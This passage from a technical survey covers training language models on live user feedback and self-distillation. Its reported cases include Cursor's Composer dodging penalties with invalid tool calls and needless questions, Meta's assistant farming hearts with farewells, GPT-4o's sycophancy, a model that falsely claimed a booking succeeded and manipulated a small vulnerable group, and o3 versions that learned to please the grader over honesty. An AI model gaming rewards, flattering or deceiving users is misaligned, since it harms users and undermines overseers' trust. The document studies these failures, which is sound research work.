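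Users also change their minds. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. The model should use that correction in the conversation, but it shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge whether each complaint or correction should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of these decisions.

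A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and test each one against the original request. Suppose a customer who asked about a refund replies to the assistant's answer: "It's the regional manager. Could you use bullet points? And how do exchanges work?" Every correct answer to the refund question has to name the regional manager, so that part should change the assistant's default behaviour. Bullet points suit only some correct answers, so that preference should apply only to those. The question about exchanges is a new request and gives no reason to change the refund answer. This division is sensible, but it depends on a model's judgement, and the retailer still has to confirm that the customer's correction is true.

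The people who react to an assistant's answers are an unrepresentative sample of its users. In Shi and colleagues' data, conversations with a complaint outnumbered those with approval by more than two to one, and most conversations had neither. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people compare models, so its users often test the models instead of asking for help they need. Peng and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same amount of data were consistently better when the reactions came from ten times as many users. A retailer could easily apply this by limiting how many examples come from any one customer.

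Users want different kinds of answers. Jin and colleagues judged that, among 5,000 WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Training on everyone's reactions together would favour expert-level answers. They therefore summarise each user's past preferences and include the summary in the prompt, both in training and in use. This works for matters of style, but not for questions such as who can approve a refund, where the answer doesn't depend on the customer's preferences.

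## Reinforcement learning on votes, edits and other user reactions

Most of the experiments in the previous section trained a model on a fixed log of past conversations. A company can also train continuously while people use the product, rewarding each version for the reactions to its own answers. One cycle has six steps:

1. Serve the current version to users.
2. Record each answer together with what the user did next, such as voting, keeping an edit or complaining.
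3. Turn the reactions into rewards.
4. Update the weights by RL.
5. Test the new version on fixed tests, and sometimes in an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results.
6. Release the new version if it passes, and start again.

### Why the data should be fresh

A policy gradient estimates how a small change in the weights would change the average reward. The estimate is only right if the answers came from the version the trainer is about to update. Suppose the retailer's assistant names the store manager in 70% of its refund answers, and an update cuts this to 10%. The old log still contains many complaints about answers that name the store manager, so a second update from it would mostly correct a mistake the assistant now seldom makes. If the new version has started sending customers to the finance department, the old log contains no reactions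 to that answer, and reweighting the old answers can't supply any.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of training on prompts from recent conversations at Meta. They describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained two copies of the same model by RL, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the latest version's conversations had 1.6% more engagement breadth (how regularly people used it) and 10.6% more depth (how much they used it, among those who used it). Both copies wrote new answers during training, so the difference came from the age of the conversations.

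*AIGQ* (2026), a paper on search suggestions at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, reports that daily RL updates based on live clicks raised the click rate throughout a ten-day A/B test. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training rather than the fresher data.

Reward models also go out of date. One of Meta's reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, agreed with human annotators on 72.5% of the pairs in its latest batch. On three later batches, the last from December, it agreed on only 56% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

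Live traffic also rules out GRPO in its usual form, because a user normally sees only one answer to each prompt. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of a commercial code-completion system. The imitation uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient algorithm, without the second model that usually estimates the expected reward, so the reward for each answer takes the place of GRPO's A. This makes the updates noisier, so PPO's limit on how far one batch can move a probability matters more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But a language model stood in for the users, so the experiment supports the algorithm but doesn't test human reactions.

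### Cursor's code completion

RLinf imitated a system from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

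Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and any further suggestions it leads to.

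Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was similar, these figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and that the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones they would have rejected.

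### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Cursor first trains Composer models with RL in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, with extra rewards for style and communication. Simulation reproduces the programmer's computer well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives this difficulty as the main reason for training on real use.

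Each cycle collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. The new version must then pass a set of tests that includes CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The whole process takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are still noisy and that progress requires large batches.

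In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller gains are. The gain in kept edits is more convincing than the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups, which were counted by a classifier that can misread messages. But an agent can raise its share of kept edits by attempting only easy ones, and Composer at one point began to do something similar.

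### How Composer escaped its penalties

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Training probably encouraged broken calls while ignoring them for the same reason that, in the first section's refund example, penalising "store" moved most of its probability to "anything else". Each penalty for a failed attempt made such attempts less likely, so other outputs had to become more likely. These included broken calls, which received no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

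In the second case, Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose, as an invented example, that a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with probability p of being kept then scores 2p − 1 on average, so asking a question scores higher whenever p is below 50%, even if the request is clear. A penalty of 0.2 for needless questions would lower that threshold to 40%.

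A quirk in Cursor's reward kept favouring questions however rare edits became, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, though they don't say how. The refund assistant could also develop a habit of asking questions like "Could you tell me more about your purchase?", which is never wrong but doesn't help the customer find the right manager.

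Clarifying questions can also receive too little credit. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. Both companies had scored messages individually, although the result depended on the whole conversation.

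### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, differing only in the weight given to the heart score, each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

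| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes several turns in a row. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

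Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. It also predicted the direction of change correctly, since hearts increased after training. But hearts were an unreliable measure of answer quality. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a cheerful but false answer could score well.

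Meta's character project had a related failure with its twelfth version. A reward model based on user conversations scored this version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

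They also decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct RL reward. People often gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, which rewarded flattery, and the predictors relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier messages. The proportion of positive votes also varied by kind of chat, so a predictor could score well by recognising the topic. In the final system, the main reward comes from trained annotators' comparisons. Predictions of thumbs-up and of whether the user will continue only help to choose among sampled answers for SFT. Seven of the eight versions released to the public still increased engagement, which measures how much people chatted, Meta's goal, rather than whether the chats were good for them.

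### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. After the update, the model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including newer data and work on memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

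Invented numbers show how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main reward | Vote reward | 80% main, 20% votes | 50% main, 50% votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one under the first mix and lower under the second. RL keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely, so a moderate change to the weights in the mix can produce a large change in behaviour.

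OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. Results on offline tests of areas such as mathematics, programming and chat were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

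*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the A/B tests preferred this version to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. After the release, employees traced the fault to the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

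By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because switching to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming.

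OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The power to block a release is probably the most useful of these changes, because in April the company overruled a warning.

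### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

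The argument depends on that "if", and the condition failed in the GPT-4o case. Users voted for what they enjoyed at the moment of voting, and they enjoyed the sycophancy. Both this fault and Cursor's excessive questions came to light only through evidence that the training didn't use. Users complained publicly about GPT-4o while votes and return rates still favoured the sycophantic version, and Cursor's staff saw the editing rate falling.

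This matters more when training cycles are short. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the fault. In that time, a five-hour cycle could have produced nine more versions, each trained on the same kind of votes.

The argument is stronger for programming than for conversation. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, and will remove a bad edit even if the message that came with it was pleasant. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may wait years for evidence of whether it was right, and a lonely person talking to an invented character may never get any. Even in programming, users only remove edits whose faults they notice, so an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the codebase and count as a success.

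### Manipulating a small group of users

About six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training could teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. They trained Llama 3 8B, now an old model, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

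In one task, the model tried to make a booking with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another task, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as drug use. When users rewarded it for supporting a harmful wish, it learned to encourage such wishes. Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users gave these rewards, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others proper advice.

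This targeting is possible because a policy gives different probabilities after different prompts. Votes from the 2% make encouragement more likely after text that resembles theirs, while everyone else's votes make it less likely after other text, so training doesn't have to favor one group over the other. The targeting also appeared when the users' descriptions no longer called them gullible, as long as something in the text distinguished them from other users.

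Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to a subtler fault, trying to talk users out of making one. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

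The users in these experiments were language models prompted to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore don't measure how many real people would do so, but they show that a very small group may be enough. An average over all users is a poor way to look for this harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A group that small would barely affect the result of an A/B test, and some of its members might vote for the answers that harmed them.

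### Learning to please the grader

A model could learn to please one kind of user without representing anything as general as "whoever is scoring me". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for that more general habit. Working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The test went as follows:

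1. Make two copies of one version.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones, although the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The models' behaviour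 changed much less during the run when a choice didn't involve the grader, such as a choice between users and developers.

gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern. Learning what the grader would reward shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a copy trained to cheat on tests.

Nobody trained these models on user reactions, and the o3 versions were not the one OpenAI released, so the evidence about live products is indirect. It suggests that RL can teach a model to work out what earns reward and to pursue it even when its developers don't want it to. In a live system, users who vote are among the graders. The finding is also a reason to trust pre-release tests less, because a model that tries to please graders may behave well whenever a situation looks like a test.

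### Results, moods and waiting

In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is reasonable, but a later reaction is more informative only if the user has found out something in the meantime. The sycophantic version brought people back more often the next day, so rewarding daily return would also have favoured sycophancy.

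| Reaction | When it arrives | What it mostly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | seconds | mood, and whether the conversation is ending |
| Another message | minutes | interest, or a problem that remains unsolved |
| Return to the product | a day or more | enjoyment and habit, sometimes usefulness |
| Accepted code suggestion | seconds | whether the code looks right |
| Edit still in the codebase | often within an hour, or later | whether the code is good enough to keep |
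| Refund approved by the manager named | days | whether the answer was true |

Quick reactions carry some information about later behaviour. Han and colleagues found that when hearts made up a ten percentage point larger share of a new user's first-day reactions, the user had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't establish that earning more hearts would keep more users. Han and colleagues considered return visits a possible future reward but warned that they are hard to predict from particular answers because many other things affect them.

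Slow rewards also conflict with the need for fresh data. If the retailer learns after two weeks who approved a refund, a company that updates its model every five hours would have released 67 versions by then. Training a reward model to predict the final result would allow quick updates, but the assistant could then exploit the predictor's errors, as Meta's twelfth version did. It is safer to make small updates based on quick reactions, then use the slow results to choose which updates to keep. That requires keeping some users on an older version long enough to compare the two.

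Composer may soon face the same delay. It now gets most feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before a user looks at the result. They expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

The retailer has far less traffic than any of these companies. If it handles 1,000 refund questions a day and users react as rarely as Meta's do, it will receive about one heart a day. That is too few for live RL on votes, and the refund records are a better source of rewards for an occasional update. Votes and complaints would still help the retailer choose which conversations a person should read.

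## Using a user's reply or a task record as the teacher's extra context

A vote is a single number, but a customer who writes back often explains what was wrong. The methods in the last two sections mostly turn such a message into a label, a reward or a rewritten answer, while self-distillation can use it directly. The trainer puts the customer's reply in the teacher's prompt, as if the model had known in advance how the customer would react, and computes how likely each token of the earlier answer is with the reply included.

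Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply this to ordinary chat logs:

1. Take a conversation x from the log, with the assistant's answer y and the user's next message o.
2. Run the model over the answer with only x in its prompt, and record the probability of each token.
3. Run it again with o added to the prompt, under a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
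4. Make each token of the answer more or less likely according to the difference:

score of token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

This is the same log q − log p as in the first section, except that the teacher's extra context is the customer's reply instead of the memo. The trainer doesn't need a rating or a better answer to copy, and the only extra computation is one more pass over existing text.

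### One exchange, token by token

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant answers "YES, water is wet." The user then complains: "I said YES or NO only." The paper shows the scores as colours, so the probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
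| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended after "YES". After the comma, "water is wet" is a likely continuation, even for a model with the complaint in its context. An RL reward of 0 for the whole answer would have penalised "YES" as heavily as the comma.

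Kleine Buening and colleagues score only the token that appears in the answer, which penalises the comma without indicating a replacement. That does no harm here because the main alternative to the comma is stopping, which gains most of the probability the comma loses. In the refund question, penalising "store" mostly raises the probability of other words in general, so comparing the full distributions would make better use of a reply such as "No, it's the regional manager".

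### Training on real conversations

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues filtered for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's reply. The table gives scores before and after training. "Hard prompts" are the mathematics and programming questions from the ArenaHard test.

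| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Apart from Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's 1.1-point gain on IFEval amounts to about six more of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Still, the method improved the models using logs that would be harmful to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on the assistant's answers in the same conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

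Filtering the conversations also helped. With 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the training was off-policy. If an older model apologised at length and the user objected, the student is penalised for an apology it might never have made, while its own faults draw no complaints because users never saw its answers. Correcting for this exactly would require the probabilities that the original models gave each token, which the logs don't contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to estimate them with a model fine-tuned on the logged answers, but this made no meaningful difference.

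Li and colleagues, in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, prove a limit on the resulting error:

size of the error in the gradient ≤ 2G × D

G is the largest gradient at any position. D measures how much the logged text differs from what the student would write, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). D is small when a retailer trains on last week's conversations with its own assistant. Training a new model on GPT-3.5's answers makes D large, so the limit guarantees very little.

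In the same paper, Li and colleagues also ran the method on 15,000 WildChat interactions from the data behind Peng and colleagues' WildReward model. Both of the models they trained got worse on all four tests. They were testing the method as a rival to their own, and they used the same learning rate and number of passes as the original experiment but trained a LoRA adapter. Noisier feedback could explain part of the difference, although random WildChat conversations had produced small gains. Because the results are so inconsistent, a company should expect to do some tuning before the method helps.

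### Learning one person's preferences

The clearest successes are in adapting a model to one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. The judge preferred Qwen3-4B's new summaries to its original ones more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The training worked as well as writing the preferences into the prompt, and sometimes better. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to them.

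In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. One of the three was to avoid empty praise such as "Good question", so the method can reduce flattery when users object to it.

The simulated users reacted to every answer and mentioned only their preferences, which real customers seldom do. In the summary experiment, the same model played the user and the judge. As judge, it was told to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy, so these results don't show whether accuracy suffered.

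### Error messages as feedback

An agent that writes code gets feedback from the computer as well as from people, and the computer's feedback is usually accurate. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* puts this feedback in the teacher's prompt. The student attempts a problem several times, and the test program reports, for example, a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. The teacher receives this message, plus a correct solution if another attempt succeeded, and rescores the failed attempt token by token.

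Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but with this method it can still learn from each error message. On 131 programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% under GRPO, and it needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. The model was scored on the same problems it trained on, with half of the tests held back for the final score, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new problems.

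The researchers then varied the extra information in the teacher's prompt. "Teacher" is how often the untrained model solved a problem with that information, and "student" is the score after 60 training steps.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

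Adding the failed attempt lowered both scores. The teacher tended to stay close to it, and got the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out.

Feedback that follows the student's own reasoning seems to work best. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, had a second model criticise each attempt step by step. Training with this critique in the teacher's prompt scored 5.3 points higher than training with a reference solution in the prompt, and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution is worded differently from the student's attempt, so the teacher pushes the student to change even its correct steps, whereas a critique lowers the probability of only the tokens where the reasoning failed. Customers' complaints have the same advantage when they are specific. "She isn't allowed to sign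 it" concerns one part of the answer, while a colleague's rewritten answer would also change the greeting.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses critiques for rewriting instead of rescoring. The model writes a second answer after reading the critique, and training makes its first answers more like these second ones. This takes more computation than rescoring, but the second answer can contain a word that the first lacked, such as "regional". In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), the teacher rescores an agent's recorded actions given what happened next.

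### Lessons from past attempts

An error message concerns only one task, but the model can learn something more general by first summarising its experience. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called OPCD. The model solves 30 problems and, without seeing an answer key, writes down a few lessons after each. One such lesson is that fixing one position simplifies problems about circular arrangements. The lessons go into the teacher's prompt, and the student trains on its own answers to new problems by reverse-KL distillation.

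The experiments also included two small puzzles whose rules the model had to work out. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player must push a box to a target.

| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 20.2% | 26.5% |
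| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B, best of 300 lists | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

Because the student also practises on many new problems, it can outperform a model that has the lessons in its prompt. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the best test score.

Putting the raw records of earlier attempts in the prompt, instead of lessons summarised from them, lowered accuracy in mathematics from 75.1% to 70.5%. A raw record includes every mistake and doesn't mark which parts are worth repeating.

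The lessons don't have to be entirely true to be useful. One of the paper's lessons for Frozen Lake is that the letter H marks a wall. It actually marks a hole, but a player who avoids H will do well either way. In a customer-service log, a similar half-truth might be "the store manager was unavailable, so send customers to the regional manager", which is right for large refunds but wrong for small ones.

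Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) turn this into a cycle in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. The deployed model plays games, a server extracts lessons from the records and trains the model on them, and the improved model then collects better records. Training continues from saved points in the games, so the server never needs access to the user's system. Success rates rose from round to round, and by the third round of Frozen Lake the answers were about 30% shorter. The improvement is more convincing than OPCD's because these runs used the final version of each model instead of picking the best one.

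They also compared sources of experience. On Sokoban, training on lessons raised the success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on raw records raised it only to 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% with lessons from its own games and 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for the smaller one to follow. The Frozen Lake grid has only nine squares, so it is unclear whether the cycle would work for something as varied as customer service.

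### Hints in production agents

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version of this method in a commercial product. Cursor's coding sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end provides little information about any one step. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

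Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools. The hint lowers the probability the model gives to the unavailable tool and raises the probability of a valid one. For that step only, training moves the model toward these probabilities when the hint is absent, while ordinary RL continues on the whole session. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication, but it doesn't report how much the hints contributed to the finished model.

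Sallade and Scharfstein (2026) report in *Productionizing self-distillation methods* that their company, Applied Compute, has used self-distillation to reduce failed tool calls and to learn from records of real work that can't be rerun. GRPO can't use such records because each contains only one attempt. An earlier article, *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026), applies a variant to private document formats, old internal software and customer preferences that change over time. Applied Compute does this work for other businesses, so these accounts are better evidence that the method is in use than of how well it works.

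With a hint, the retailer can also use a customer's complaint only to find the faulty answer. Its staff then check the answer against the memo and write the hint themselves: "Refunds above 500 euros need the regional manager." The customer's words never enter the teacher's prompt, so a confused or angry message can't distort what the model learns. This takes staff time, but they can reuse one hint for every conversation with the same mistake.

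### How far a correction should reach

If a customer's reply asks for bullet points and the whole reply goes into the teacher's prompt, training makes bullet points more likely for everyone who asks a similar question. To prevent this, Li and colleagues first sort the parts of each reply into requirements, preferences and remarks that should change nothing. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the parts found in the real conversations were requirements, 43% were preferences and 38% were remarks, so about four fifths of the parts gave no reason to change the default answer.

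The paper's full method, SLIFT, trains two LoRA adapters on the same frozen model. The first learns only from requirements, by self-distillation on the logged answers:

loss = KL(adapted model ‖ model that sees the requirements) + 0.5 × KL(adapted model ‖ original model)

The second term discourages changes that aren't needed to meet the requirements. The other adapter handles preferences. It takes a question and the first adapter's answer, and either leaves the answer unchanged or writes a short instruction for revising it. It isn't given the original user's reply, so it must predict from the question whether bullet points would suit the answer.

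The table compares SLIFT with putting the whole reply in the teacher's prompt. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Model and training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Whole reply | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Requirements only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| Ministral 14B, untrained | 65.9 | 63.8 | 52.3 |
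| Whole reply | 63.5 | 60.8 | 50.5 |
| Requirements only | 67.3 | 64.3 | 52.2 |
| Both adapters | 69.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |

The second adapter has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral's second adapter only on examples that needed a revision, the model's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6. The complete method revised 13% of IFEval answers and none on MMLU-Pro. It needs a second model call for every answer and a third for those it revises. Using the first adapter alone avoids these extra calls and gives most of Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval, but little of Ministral's.

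The sorting is also imperfect. A separate model agreed with 84% of the requirement labels on real feedback. The more important limitation is that the sorter has only the question and the model's existing knowledge to determine whether a correct answer would have to include the customer's point. An assistant that has never been given the memo can't distinguish a true correction about refunds from a false one.

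Lessons from different users can conflict too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, work out what a student learns when the trainer keeps switching between teachers with different lessons. With forward KL, the student's target is the ordinary average of their probabilities, as with the retailer's two conflicting memos. With reverse KL, it is the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose half the lessons give "regional" 0.90 and "store" 0.05, the other half give the reverse, and all give "anything else" 0.05:

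"regional" and "store": √(0.90 × 0.05) = 0.212 each

"anything else": √(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.05

total Z = 0.474

After rescaling, "regional" and "store" get 0.447 each and "anything else" gets 0.105, twice what any teacher gave it. The total Z also measures agreement, since it equals 1 only when all the teachers give the same probabilities.

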